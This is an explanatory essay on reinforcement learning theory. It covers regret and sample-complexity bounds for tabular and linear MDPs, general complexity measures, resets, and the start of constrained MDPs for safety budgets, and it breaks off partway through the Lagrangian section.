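# Can sample-efficient approximate algorithms extend reinforcement learning to large problems and keep it safe?

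## Large state spaces, sample efficiency and the meanings of "safe"

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. Nobody shows it the right actions, so it has to infer them from the rewards, some of which come many steps later. Its best-known successes are in games, where a failed attempt uses only computing time. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) mentions other uses, such as clinical trials and autonomous systems, where collecting data is slow, expensive or risky. In these settings, the program will face far more situations than it can ever try out, and some of its mistakes could hurt people.

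### States, policies and values

The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′|s,a) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward r(s,a). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π gives the action, or the probabilities of actions, in each state.

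In the summer-school lecture *Large scale learning and planning in reinforcement learning*, Csaba Szepesvári (2021) uses a toy example of a car engine that can be cool, warm or "toast" (burnt out). Driving slowly earns 1 per step and driving fast earns 2. A cool engine stays cool at low speed and is equally likely to stay cool or turn warm at high speed. A warm engine is equally likely to cool down or stay warm at low speed, but burns out at high speed. A burnt-out engine earns nothing from then on.

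The value function V^π(s) is the expected total future reward from state s under policy π. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 usually shrinks later rewards, so that a reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times its face value. The function Q^π(s,a) is the same total when the first action is a and π takes over afterwards. For the best possible policy, these values satisfy the Bellman equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P(\cdot|s,a)}\Big[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\Big]$$

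The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of acting as well as possible from the state it leads to.

If γ = 0.9 and the driver goes fast when the engine is cool and slowly when it is warm, then V(cool) = 2 + 0.9 × (½V(cool) + ½V(warm)) and V(warm) = 1 + 0.9 × (½V(cool) + ½V(warm)). Solving these equations gives V(cool) = 15.5 and V(warm) = 14.5. This policy is optimal because changing the action once in either state gives a lower value. Going slowly once from cool gives 1 + 0.9 × 15.5 = 14.95, and going fast from warm gives 2. Always driving slowly has a value of 10, and always driving fast has a value of about 5.3 from a cool start.

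For larger problems, one can solve the equation by value iteration, which starts from any guess and repeatedly applies the right-hand side. Chi and colleagues recount that each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ. In the car example, 48 passes starting from zero bring every estimate within 0.1 of the true value. But value iteration is a planning method that requires knowing P and r, which a reinforcement learner has to discover.

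### Measuring what learning costs

Theorists measure the price of that discovery in two ways. Sample complexity is the number of interactions that an algorithm needs to find, with high probability, a policy within a given error ε of the best. Regret is the total reward that it loses during learning, compared with following the best policy from the start. If learning runs over K episodes of H steps each, and the algorithm plays policy π_k in episode k from starting state s_k, then

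$$\text{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(V^*(s_k) - V^{\pi_k}(s_k)\big).$$

Szepesvári points out that comparing algorithms by their worst-case total reward is uninformative, because in the worst MDP every reward is zero and all algorithms tie. Regret avoids this problem by measuring how much reward an algorithm loses relative to one specialized for the same MDP. But regret is still a single sum, so a thousand trivial losses and one disaster can produce the same regret.

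Both measures depend on how the learner gets its data.

- With online interaction, the learner starts an episode, acts, and lives with the consequences until the episode ends.
- A generative model is a simulator that returns a sample transition from any state and action the learner asks about. The learner can burn out a simulated engine a thousand times and harm nothing.
- With a fixed dataset, somebody else has already acted, and the learner can only study the records (researchers call this offline or batch learning).

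The simulator is the easiest of these to work with, but it is often unavailable. *Decision-making and dynamical systems*, a University of Illinois description of a research theme, states that real applications rarely come with high-quality simulators.

With an existing dataset, any dangerous trial and error has already happened, but learning depends on coverage, meaning how well the data reach the states and actions that good policies visit. Chi and colleagues measure coverage by the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, between how often the best policy visits the pair and how often the data contain it. If the best policy spends 10% of its time on a pair that makes up 0.1% of the data, the ratio is at least 100. Poor coverage can make the amount of data needed grow exponentially. Szepesvári presents a lower bound showing that, when an earlier policy collected the data, some MDPs with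 S states, A actions and horizon H require on the order of A^min(S−1,H)/ε² observations. In these MDPs, the states form a chain, and progress always requires the action that the earlier policy chose least often. That policy takes each such action with probability at most 1/A, so it almost never reaches the informative reward at the end of the chain.

### Why tables fail

The simplest learners, which theorists understand very well, keep a table with one entry for each state and action. Zhang and colleagues' Monotonic Value Propagation algorithm finds an ε-optimal policy within about SAH³/ε² episodes, up to constants and logarithms, when each reward lies between 0 and 1 and the transition probabilities may differ from step to step. It works by optimism, adding to each estimated value a bonus that shrinks as data accumulate. The bonus is excellent for exploration but raises a safety concern,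 because it draws the learner to the actions it knows least about.

Now put in numbers. Take a million states, 10 actions, a horizon of 10 and an error of 0.1, which is 1% of the largest possible total reward:

$$\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2} = \frac{10^6 \times 10 \times 10^3}{10^{-2}} = 10^{12}\ \text{episodes}.$$

At a thousand episodes per second, that takes about 32 years.

No tabular algorithm can improve on this order in the worst case, because a matching lower bound shows that any tabular learner must incur regret of order √(SAH³K) on some MDP. *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (2020) gives a complete proof. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) writes the bound as √(H²SAT), which is the same quantity because T = KH is the total number of steps. Regret of this size means an average loss of √(SAH³/K) per episode, which falls to ε only when K reaches SAH³/ε².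 According to Chi and colleagues, even a generative model would not reduce the order of the sample size.

On the tabular problem, an earlier algorithm, UCBVI, reached the optimal regret rate only after about S³AH³ episodes, which is 10²² in the example above. The newer method removes that delay, but no algorithm can remove the factor S.

A problem with a million states is small. Twenty yes-or-no variables produce more than a million combinations, and each further variable doubles the count. The mathematician Richard Bellman called this growth the curse of dimensionality. Go has around 10¹⁷⁰ states (Herrmann and Abel, 2025, *Value Function Approximation*). A dexterous robot arm has infinitely many, because its state has about 60 continuous dimensions.

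The one way around the factor S is to look ahead only from the current state. With a simulator, a planner can sample a tree of possible futures whose size does not depend on the total number of states but grows exponentially with the horizon. With 10 actions and 100 steps, the tree has at least 10¹⁰⁰ branches. Szepesvári concludes that without further structure, the work any algorithm does must grow either with S or exponentially with the horizon. The University of Alberta's *Introductions*, lecture notes for a course on the theory, says that the worst case can be avoided only by changing the problem.

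### Function approximation and its risks

The usual change is to assume that the value function has a compact description. Function approximation replaces the table with a parametrised function, for example

$$V(s) \approx \theta_1\varphi_1(s) + \dots + \theta_d\varphi_d(s),$$

where the φ's are known features of the state and the learner has only to find the d numbers θ. Deep reinforcement learning puts a neural network in place of this sum.

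*Function approximation*, a set of lecture slides, traces the idea of approximating the value function to a 1963 article about dividing a budget among successive activities. A grid over the possible budgets is manageable for one resource, but its size grows exponentially with the number of resources. The 1963 method evaluates the Bellman equation at a limited number of chosen points, fits a polynomial through the results, and uses that polynomial as the value function for the step before. If the amount of computation per maximisation is held fixed, the total no longer depends on the number of resources. The article optimistically predicted "very few allocation processes which still resist our efforts".

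Finding a good policy is a separate matter, and it first requires realizability, which means that the function to be learned lies in the chosen class of functions. *An Incomplete Theory for RL*, a blog post on open problems, distinguishes classes of models, of value functions and of policies. Assuming realizability for a class of models is the strongest of the three assumptions, since each model determines an optimal value function, which in turn determines a policy. Theorists hope that the number of samples needed grows with the logarithm of the size of the class. A class of 2¹⁰⁰ candidate functions would then contribute a factor of about 69, however many states there are.

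Small approximation errors can lead to much larger losses in value. If an estimate is within ε of Q* everywhere, the policy that always picks the action with the highest estimate can lose up to 2ε/(1−γ) in value. With γ = 0.9, an error of 0.1 in the estimates can reduce the value by 2.

It can also fail completely. In 1995 Leemon Baird published a now widely taught counterexample, a tiny MDP in which all rewards are zero. The correct value is therefore zero everywhere, and his linear function can represent it exactly by setting all its weights to zero. Yet the standard update sends the weights to infinity when it updates all states equally often, rather than as often as the policy visits them. A two-state example shows how this can happen. Suppose a single weight w gives the first state the value w and the second the value 2w, and the first state leads to the second with no reward. With γ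 = 0.9, the update at the first state pulls w towards 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w. So w grows, which raises the target and makes w grow again. Updates at the second state could pull w back down, but only if the data contain enough of them. A table avoids this problem because changing one entry leaves the others unchanged.

In Baird's example, learning diverges even though realizability holds. Many proofs therefore assume further conditions, such as completeness, which means that applying the Bellman update to any function in the class gives another function in the class. Linear MDPs, whose rewards and transitions are linear in known features, satisfy completeness by construction.

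### Adding a safety constraint

Nothing so far distinguishes a harmful outcome from a merely unprofitable one. The constrained MDP (CMDP) adds a second signal, the cost c(s,a), and a budget b. Write V_r^π(ρ) for the expected total reward of policy π from a starting distribution ρ, and V_c^π(ρ) for its expected total cost. The problem is then

$$\max_\pi\ V_r^\pi(\rho) \quad\text{subject to}\quad V_c^\pi(\rho)\le b.$$

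The Slater constant ζ = b − min_π V_c^π(ρ) is the gap between the budget and the lowest cost that any policy achieves. When ζ is small, only policies with near-minimal cost meet the budget, and a small estimation error can push the chosen policy over it. Some results therefore guarantee only relaxed feasibility, where the returned policy may exceed the budget by a small amount, rather than strict feasibility, which allows no excess.

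In the car example, suppose every action taken while the engine is warm has a cost of 1. From a cool start, the policy that earned 15.5 has an expected discounted cost of 4.5. Always driving slowly costs 0, so with a budget of 2, the Slater constant is 2. The best policy within the budget is random. It drives fast about 31% of the time when the engine is cool, and it earns about 12.4. Unlike an ordinary MDP, which always has an optimal policy without randomness, a CMDP may need a random one.

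### Five meanings of "safe"

Researchers use the word for guarantees of very different strength. From weakest to strongest:

1. The final policy keeps its expected cost within the budget. What happens during learning does not count, and neither does the spread around the average. A policy that costs nothing in 99 runs and 100 in the hundredth meets a budget of 1.
2. Every policy that the learner plays, in every episode of learning, keeps its expected cost within the budget. This is one form of safe exploration. It protects whoever is nearby while the learner is still bad at its task, though still only on average.
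3. A limit holds in every state the system enters, for example a minimum distance from a pedestrian at all times. Averages no longer help, since one violation breaks the guarantee.
4. The system does no irreversible harm. It must stay out of traps, states or events from which no later action can recover the lost value, including traps that no one has listed in advance. Trial and error is little use here, because the informative trial is the harmful one.
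5. The system behaves in a way that its designers would endorse if they saw all of it, including consequences that they never wrote into a cost.

The first three are nested, provided the budget is at least the sum of the step-by-step limits. The last two require knowledge that a cost signal may not contain. In the car example, the cost counts only actions taken with a warm engine, so it stops accumulating once the engine burns out. From a warm start, the lowest-cost policy is to drive fast at once and destroy the engine, for a total cost of 1. Driving slowly forever has a total cost of about 1.8. With a budget of 1.5, every policy that satisfies the constraint must burn out the engine at least some of the time.

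The first two meanings, and some versions of the third, fit easily into theorems about CMDPs. When an abstract describes reinforcement learning as "safe", readers may need to check which of the five meanings applies.

### The research aim

Researchers have long wanted to solve large problems efficiently. In *Towards the theory of efficient planning in large MDPs*, Szepesvári (2022) recalls that Bellman and his co-workers were using linear approximation in the 1960s and hoped it would work in general, but that a clear theoretical formulation was missing until recently. In *Efficient Planning in Large MDPs with Weak Linear Function Approximation*, Szepesvári states the goal for planning as a runtime that does not depend on the number of states. Neither statement addresses safety. The University of Illinois theme covers both scale and safety. The shortfalls it lists include the data-inefficiency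 of the most successful algorithms, the scarcity of research on learning under real-world constraints such as safety, and the lack of a theory for large state spaces.

Researchers who want both scale and safety take different approaches. Some look for structure that makes large problems learnable, and expect safety to build on that. Others argue that a safety constraint makes learning only a little harder. A stricter group requires the learner to stay within the constraint in every episode. Control engineers tend to prefer a safety filter outside the learned policy that replaces or corrects actions it cannot certify as safe. The developers of the largest systems mostly scale up with deep learning, then rely on training and tests for safety.

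Researchers disagree about four questions: whether real problems have the structure that the proofs assume, whether the algorithms with proven guarantees can run in reasonable time, whether a learner can avoid irreversible mistakes, and whether meeting a stated constraint amounts to behaving safely.

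## The case that structure makes large problems learnable

The estimate of 32 years for a million states rests on a lower bound for the worst tabular problem, in which the learner can infer nothing about one state from another. Learning theorists reply that few problems worth solving are like this. A delivery robot that has learned how its wheels behave on wet tiles in one corridor knows something about every tiled corridor. If d numbers capture everything that carries over between states, the experience needed should grow with d and not depend on the number of states.

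Theorists have proved versions of this claim for a growing number of problems. Tor Lattimore and Csaba Szepesvári's tutorial in Statistical Science's *Special Issue on Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents the core ideas: working backwards from the end of the task, optimism about what is still uncertain, and the eluder dimension, which measures how often a class of functions can surprise the learner.

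### Linear MDPs

The best-understood structured problem is the linear MDP. It comes with a list of d features φ(s,a) for each state and action, which the learner knows, and at each step h of an episode the transitions and rewards satisfy

$$P_h(s'|s,a) = \langle \varphi(s,a), \mu_h(s')\rangle, \qquad r_h(s,a) = \langle \varphi(s,a), \theta_h\rangle.$$

The learner does not know μ_h or θ_h.

The definition is easiest to picture when the features are positive and add up to 1. One example is a taxi in a city with ten districts. The state is the taxi's exact address, so there are millions of states. Each choice of where to cruise gives known probabilities of picking up a passenger bound for each district, and those probabilities are the features. The driver doesn't know where in each district trips tend to end, but that pattern is the same wherever the taxi came from. The driver therefore has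 ten patterns to learn, however many addresses there are.

Every finite tabular MDP is also a linear MDP, with one feature for each state-action pair and d = SA. The definition therefore covers every finite problem, but it helps only when d is small.

The useful consequence concerns values. Substituting the definition into the Bellman equation for any policy π gives

$$Q^\pi_h(s,a) = \Big\langle \varphi(s,a),\ \theta_h + \sum_{s'}\mu_h(s')\,V^\pi_{h+1}(s')\Big\rangle.$$

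The second term in the brackets does not depend on s or a. Every policy's value function is therefore linear in the features, and the learner needs only d numbers per step to describe it. The same substitution works with any function in place of V^π, so linear MDPs satisfy completeness. The learner also never has to estimate μ_h, which in the taxi example would mean estimating a probability for every address.

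### LSVI-UCB, step by step

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, gave the first algorithm for linear MDPs that needs neither a simulator nor extra assumptions and whose runtime and sample complexity are both polynomial. Its name, LSVI-UCB, stands for least-squares value iteration with upper confidence bounds. Before each episode, it works backwards from the last step to the first:

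1. It takes every transition it has ever observed at step h and computes a target for each one, which is the reward plus the highest estimated value available in the next state, max_a′ Q_{h+1}(s′,a′). After the last step, this future value is zero.
2. It fits the targets with a regularised linear regression on the features. With Λ_h = λI + Σφφᵀ, where the sum runs over the past observations at that step, the weights are w_h = Λ_h⁻¹ Σ φ × target.
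3. It adds a bonus for uncertainty and caps the result at H, the largest possible total reward:

$$Q_h(s,a) = \min\Big\{ w_h^\top\varphi(s,a) + \beta\sqrt{\varphi(s,a)^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\varphi(s,a)},\ H\Big\}.$$

Then it plays the episode, taking in each state the action with the highest Q_h, and adds the new transitions to its records.

The square root in the bonus measures how little data the learner has in a given direction of feature space. Suppose d = 2, λ = 1, and the learner has made 99 observations, all with features (1, 0). Then Λ_h is diagonal with entries 100 and 1. An action with features (1, 0) gets a bonus of β/10, even in a state the learner has never entered. An action with features (0, 1) gets the full β, and one with features (0.6, 0.8) gets about 0.8β. A tabular method would give the full bonus to every state-action pair the learner had not tried.

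### Why optimism limits regret

Jin and colleagues set β to a constant times dH times the square root of a logarithm. They prove that, with this choice, the estimate Q_h is with high probability at least the true optimal value for every state and action.

Now consider an episode in which the learner loses a lot compared with the best policy. Its estimate for the starting state was at least as high as the best achievable value, and the policy it played was worth much less, so the estimate was far too high. But an estimate can exceed the truth only by about twice the bonuses that the learner meets along the way. Writing V̂_k for the estimate in episode k and φ_h for the features visited at step h, and leaving out random noise that mostly averages out,

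$$V^*(s_k) - V^{\pi_k}(s_k)\ \le\ \hat V_k(s_k) - V^{\pi_k}(s_k)\ \lesssim\ 2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\beta\sqrt{\varphi_h^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\varphi_h}.$$

So a bad episode has to pass through actions with large bonuses, and passing through them shrinks those bonuses. With only d directions to learn about, this cannot go on for long. Over K episodes, the square roots at any one step add up to at most about √(dK). There are H steps and β is about dH, so the total regret is at most about

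$$H \times dH \times \sqrt{dK} = \sqrt{d^3H^4K}.$$

Jin and colleagues write the same bound as √(d³H³T), where T = KH. Neither S nor A appears in it.

One factor of √d in this result arises because the errors in the regression targets are not independent of the data. The targets contain Q_{h+1}, which the algorithm has computed from the same episodes. The proof therefore bounds the error for every value function the algorithm could have produced, which requires a larger β.

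By the same conversion as for tables, an average loss of ε takes d³H⁴/ε² episodes. With 10 features, a horizon of 10 and an error of 0.1,

$$\frac{d^3H^4}{\varepsilon^2} = \frac{10^3\times 10^4}{10^{-2}} = 10^9\ \text{episodes},$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. At a thousand episodes per second, that takes about 12 days, whether the problem has a million states or as many as Go. (Jin and colleagues' own remark on sample complexity gives d³H³/ε² episodes, a factor of H fewer than their theorem implies.)

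The guarantee allows many failures during learning. After 10⁹ episodes, the bound on total regret is 10⁸. One episode can lose at most 10, so ten million episodes could fail completely without violating the bound.

Jin and colleagues also cover problems that are only approximately linear. If the true transitions and rewards differ from a linear model by at most η, the extra loss per episode is about ηdH². For d = H = 10 that is 1,000η, so keeping the extra loss below 0.1 requires η to be below about 0.0001. At η = 0.01 the extra loss equals the largest possible reward per episode, so the theorem no longer guarantees anything.

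### The best current rates

Zhou, Gu and Szepesvári (2020) proved in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture Markov Decision Processes* that no algorithm can guarantee regret below order dH√T in a related model, where the learner knows d complete transition models and has to find the weights that combine them. Later papers apply the same lower bound to linear MDPs, where it is written as d√(H³K). LSVI-UCB's regret bound is larger by a factor of √(dH), which corresponds to dH times as many episodes for the same average regret, or 100 times as many in the example.

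He, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes*, closed that gap with LSVI-UCB++. The algorithm removes a factor of √H by giving less weight to observations with noisy outcomes. To remove the √d, the proof splits each estimated value function into the optimal one and a remainder. The optimal value function is fixed and does not depend on the data, so only the remainder needs a bound that holds for every function the algorithm might produce, and the remainder shrinks as the estimates improve. The algorithm also recomputes its value functions only when the determinant of some Λ_h has doubled, which happens about dH log K times. Its total runtime therefore grows in proportion to K, while LSVI-UCB's grows with K².

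Hu and colleagues had already claimed this rate in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2022), but the original version contained an error in the construction of one of its value functions. After He and colleagues pointed out the error, Hu and colleagues repaired their proof with the new updating rule.

The full regret bound of LSVI-UCB++ is d√(H³K) + d⁷H⁸. The second term equals 10¹⁵ in the running example, though theorists usually ignore it because it does not grow with K. *Efficient Variance-Aware Reinforcement Learning in Time-Inhomogeneous Linear MDPs* (2026) presents VA-LSVI-UCB++, which has the best rate so far and reduces the second term to d⁵H⁴, or 10⁹.

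| Algorithm or bound | Regret in the worst case | Episodes for error 0.1 | Episodes for error 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSVI-UCB (2019) | √(d³H⁴K) | 10⁹ | 10¹³ |
| LSVI-UCB++ (2022) | d√(H³K) + d⁷H⁸ | 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁸ |
| VA-LSVI-UCB++ (2026) | d√(H³K) + d⁵H⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹² |
| Lower bound | d√(H³K) | 10⁷ | 10¹¹ |

The figures are for d = H = 10 and again leave out constants and logarithms. At an error of 0.1, the oldest algorithm has the best guarantee. The 2026 bound becomes better when the error falls below about 1/d², which is 0.01 here. The LSVI-UCB++ bound becomes better than the oldest algorithm's only when the error falls below about 10⁻⁸. Any of these algorithms may learn faster than its proof guarantees.

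The 2026 bound also has a finer form that is smaller when the problem is more predictable. This form is d√(H·Var) + d⁵H⁴, where Var is the total unpredictability of the next state's value along the path the learner took. In a deterministic problem Var is zero, so the regret does not grow with the number of episodes, apart from logarithmic factors.

Learning is also easier when the best action in each state beats every inferior one by at least a fixed gap. *Logarithmic Regret for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) shows that the regret of LSVI-UCB then grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, at a rate of d³H⁵/gap. It also proves a lower bound of dH/gap, so the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of a million when d = H = 10.

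Matching bounds also exist for a nonlinear class. In a multinomial logistic MDP, the probability of each next state is proportional to the exponential of a linear score, as in the output layer of many neural networks. *Minimax Optimal Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Multinomial Logistic MDPs* (Boudart and Gaillard, 2026) proves upper and lower regret bounds of dH²σ√K for this class, equal up to logarithmic factors. The term σ, which is at most ½, measures how much the optimal value of the next state varies along the learner's path. For one family of robust control problems, σ is of order 1/H, which reduces the regret by a factor of H and the number of episodes needed by a factor of H².

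### Bellman rank and the eluder dimension

Theorists have looked for measures of difficulty that apply to any problem and any class of functions, so that they don't need a separate proof for every kind of model.

Bellman rank, introduced in 2017, is the rank of an imaginary table with one row for each policy that could bring the learner to step h and one column for each candidate value function. Each entry is the candidate's average Bellman error on the states the policy reaches. This error is the gap between the value the candidate assigns to a state and the reward plus the value it assigns to the next state. The table can be enormous, but if its rank is 10, a candidate with zero average error under ten well-chosen policies has zero average error under all of them, so a few experiments can rule out a wrong candidate.

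Linear MDPs have low Bellman rank. A policy affects the distribution of the next state only through its average feature vector, which has d numbers, so the rank is at most d. Jin and colleagues note that an algorithm called Olive learns any problem of low Bellman rank from few samples, though in general not in reasonable computing time.

The eluder dimension measures the class of functions instead. It is the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which, at each new input, two functions in the class can still clearly disagree despite nearly agreeing on all the earlier inputs. For linear functions of d features, it is about d. For a class in which each function is zero except at one of a million points, it is about a million, because a learner that finds a zero at one point still doesn't know which of the other points is nonzero. Problems with generalised linear value functions, which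 apply a fixed nonlinear function to the output of a linear one, also have a low eluder dimension.

*Bellman Eluder Dimension* (2021) combines the two ideas. It counts surprises in the Bellman errors over the distributions of states that policies produce, rather than over single inputs. A problem has a low Bellman eluder dimension if it has low Bellman rank, or if it has a low eluder dimension and completeness holds. The paper also proves that this class of problems is strictly larger than the other two combined. It contains, for example, kernel reactive POMDPs, in which the learner sees an observation instead of the state, and the optimal value depends only on the current observation. The hidden states may have infinitely many features, provided that only a few matter much.

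The paper's algorithm, GOLF, is a general version of optimism. It keeps a set of candidate value functions, picks the one that predicts the highest reward from the start, and plays an episode according to it. It then computes how badly each candidate violates the Bellman equation on all the data so far, and discards those that do much worse than the best fit from a second class of functions. Playing the chosen candidate therefore either earns the reward it predicted or produces data that eliminate that candidate.

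### The decision-estimation coefficient

A low Bellman eluder dimension is sufficient but not necessary for learning, and optimism is not always a good way to learn. Suppose that exactly one of 1,024 slot machines pays out, and that there are also ten buttons, which pay nothing but each reveal a different binary digit of the winning machine's number. Pressing all ten buttons would identify the winning machine. An optimistic learner never presses any of them, because it knows that no button can be the best action. Instead, it tries the machines one after another, about 500 on average.

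*The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021) introduced a measure that takes such information into account, the decision-estimation coefficient. The learner has a class of possible models M and a current estimate M̄. It chooses a probability distribution p over policies, and the coefficient is

$$\text{dec}_\gamma = \min_{p}\ \max_{M}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim p}\Big[\underbrace{V_M^{*}-V_M^{\pi}}_{\text{regret if } M \text{ is true}} -\ \gamma\,\underbrace{D^2\big(M(\pi),\bar M(\pi)\big)}_{\text{information gained}}\Big].$$

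The distance D measures how differently M and the estimate predict the outcome of playing π. The coefficient is small if the learner can find a mixture of policies that, whichever model is true, either loses little or reveals that the estimate is wrong. Pressing the buttons loses one round's winnings each time, but the outcome distinguishes the models.

The Estimation-to-Decisions algorithm samples its decision from the minimising distribution in every round and updates its estimate with any supervised learning method. Over T rounds its regret is at most about dec_γ × T + γ × log|M|, where |M| is the number of models in the class. If the coefficient dec_γ is at most C/γ, the best choice of γ gives a bound of about 2√(C·T·log|M|). With C = 10 and 2¹⁰⁰ candidate models, the bound on average regret per round falls to 0.1 after about 280,000 rounds.

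The 2021 paper also proves a lower bound in terms of the same coefficient and reports that it recovers essentially all the hardness results then available for reinforcement learning. So the coefficient determines both which classes of models are learnable and how to learn them. The monograph *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) treats this double role as its central theme. It argues that ordinary statistical learning has roughly one algorithm, whereas in interactive problems the right algorithm depends on the class of models.

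The upper and lower bounds do not quite match. *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (2023) tightens them but leaves one gap, the log|M| term above, which comes from estimating the model.

### Coverability

The measures so far depend on which functions or models the learner considers. Coverability depends only on the environment and the policies available in it. Write d^π_h(s,a) for the probability that policy π is in state s and takes action a at step h. The coverability coefficient is

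$$C_{\text{cov}} = \min_{\mu}\ \max_{\pi,h,s,a}\ \frac{d^{\pi}_h(s,a)}{\mu_h(s,a)}.$$

This is the coverage ratio of the best possible dataset. It is small if a single data distribution μ covers every policy well. The learner does not need to know μ.

A maze with 20 left-or-right choices in a row, and paths that never rejoin, has about a million end points, and for each one there is a policy that reaches it with certainty. Any fixed dataset has to be spread over all of these end points, so the coefficient is at least a million.

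A robot with a camera might move between 50 positions with 4 actions while traffic passes outside the window. The images never repeat, so the number of states is practically infinite. But the traffic does not react to the robot, and the robot's position can be recovered from the image. Theorists call this an exogenous block MDP, and its coverability coefficient is at most 50 × 4 = 200. Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin remark in *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* that coverability is essentially the only useful structural property these problems have been shown to have. According to *An Incomplete Theory for RL*, GOLF learns any problem with low coverability from few samples if its class of value functions satisfies completeness.

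### When the features are unknown

A linear MDP assumes the learner knows the feature map φ, which somebody would have to supply in practice. A low-rank MDP has the same formula for the transitions, but φ is unknown. The learner has only a class of candidate feature maps, such as all those that a certain neural network can represent, and has to find the right one while it explores.

A simple case is the robot with the camera but without the traffic. If an image shows which of 50 positions the robot occupies, the next image depends on the current one only through the probabilities of moving to each position. Those probabilities form a vector of 50 features, but computing them requires a decoder that turns images into positions, which the learner does not have.

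LSVI-UCB cannot run when the features are unknown, because its regression needs them as inputs. Low-rank MDPs remain learnable in principle because their coverability is at most dA, so the bound depends on the number of actions again but still not on the number of states. Not knowing the features adds a factor of log|Φ|, where Φ is the class of candidate feature maps, and possibly worsens the dependence on everything else.

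### What resets add

GOLF needs completeness because of a problem called double sampling. Suppose an action earns nothing immediately and leads with equal chance to a state worth 0 or a state worth 2. The action's correct value is 1, but each observed outcome differs from that by 1, so even the correct estimate has a squared error of 1. A learner that sees only one outcome from each state cannot tell this noise from a real mistake. GOLF avoids the problem by comparing each candidate with the best fit in its second class of functions, which works only if that class contains the right answer.

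Mhammedi and colleagues remove the obstacle with a simulator that lets the learner return to any state it has already visited and continue from there. This is weaker than a generative model, which would also let the learner ask about states it has never reached. Their algorithm, SimGolf, goes back to each state-action pair on its path, samples many next states and averages them. With 100 samples, the squared error of the correct estimate in the example falls from 1 to about 0.01, making wrong candidates easy to identify.

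SimGolf needs only low coverability and a class 𝒬 that contains the optimal value function. The number of samples is about

$$\frac{H^5\,C_{\text{cov}}^2\,\log|\mathcal{Q}|}{\varepsilon^4}.$$

For a low-rank MDP with d = 10, 10 actions, a horizon of 10, an error of 0.1 and 2¹⁰⁰ candidate functions, this comes to about 7 × 10¹⁴, and halving the error multiplies that by 16. The total is some 700,000 times the figure for LSVI-UCB, which is given the features. Still, the result is the first guarantee for exogenous block MDPs in full generality. Earlier online algorithms required either deterministic movement between the hidden states or observations that split into separate relevant and irrelevant parts.

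SimGolf is not computationally efficient, so Mhammedi and colleagues offer a more practical algorithm, RVFS (Recursive Value Function Search), which combines search with learned values, much as the game-playing program AlphaZero does. RVFS needs a stronger form of coverability. It also needs either a function class that contains the value functions of all policies, or one that contains the optimal value function, provided there is a clear gap in value between the best action and the rest.

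Both algorithms use the simulator only in training, so the policies they return run without it. Experiments also support resets. Go-Explore, a program that returns to promising states it has already found, did far better on the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* than agents that had to start each attempt from the beginning. But resets are available only where someone can restore an earlier state exactly, which is possible in a video game but not with a medical patient.

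### What the theorists have not yet shown

Mhammedi and colleagues conjecture that, without resets, low coverability and a class containing the optimal value function are not enough for sample-efficient learning. Nobody has proved this or found an algorithm that refutes it. The corresponding conditions are known not to be enough for learning from a fixed dataset.

*An Incomplete Theory for RL* explains why the online question matters. It calls completeness a strange assumption because adding a function to a complete class can make it incomplete, whereas a class that contains the optimal value function still contains it after any addition. Practitioners make their networks larger and expect no harm from it, so the author concludes that much of the theory is at odds with practice.

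He also describes what proving the conjecture would involve. Learning is possible when the learner has a manageable class of complete models, so a counterexample needs many more models than value functions, roughly 2^(2^H) models to 2^H value functions, where H is the horizon. With a horizon of 10, that means about 10³⁰⁸ different environments, all with low coverability, that share about a thousand value functions. He knows of no such construction.

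Learning is harder when the learner has only a class of policies. No algorithm can then make full use of low coverability, even with a simulator. Theorists therefore assume that the learner is given good starting distributions, but even then the classical methods need a completeness condition of their own. It is an open problem whether a class containing the optimal policy would be enough.

Jin and colleagues concede that linear transitions may be a strong requirement in practice. Their proof uses only a weaker property, that the expected next value is linear for the value functions the algorithm produces. But they show that the assumption can't be relaxed much in general. Suppose that the number of states is finite and that every state has at least two actions with different features. If the Bellman update for every policy turns linear functions into linear functions, then the transitions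 must be linear.

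## The case that safety constraints add little to the cost of learning

The bounds for linear MDPs and related models concern reward alone. With a safety budget, the learner must also estimate how much of that budget a policy uses. Some theorists argue that this adds little difficulty, because one can turn a constrained problem into a series of ordinary ones, each with a slightly different reward. Most of the existing proofs then carry over with modestly weaker bounds.

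### Putting a price on cost

The tool for this is the Lagrangian. It charges the learner a price λ ≥ 0, called the multiplier, for each unit of cost above the budget b, and pays the same amount for each unit below it:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = V_r^\pi(\rho) - \lambda\big(V_c^\pi(\rho) - b\big).$$

Suppose an opponent sees the policy and then picks λ to minimise L. If the policy exceeds the budget, the opponent can make L arbitrarily low by increasing λ. Otherwise, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves the plain reward. So the policy that maximises L against this opponent is the best policy within the budget.

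Regrouping the terms gives

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = V^\pi_{r-\lambda c}(\rho) + \lambda b.$$

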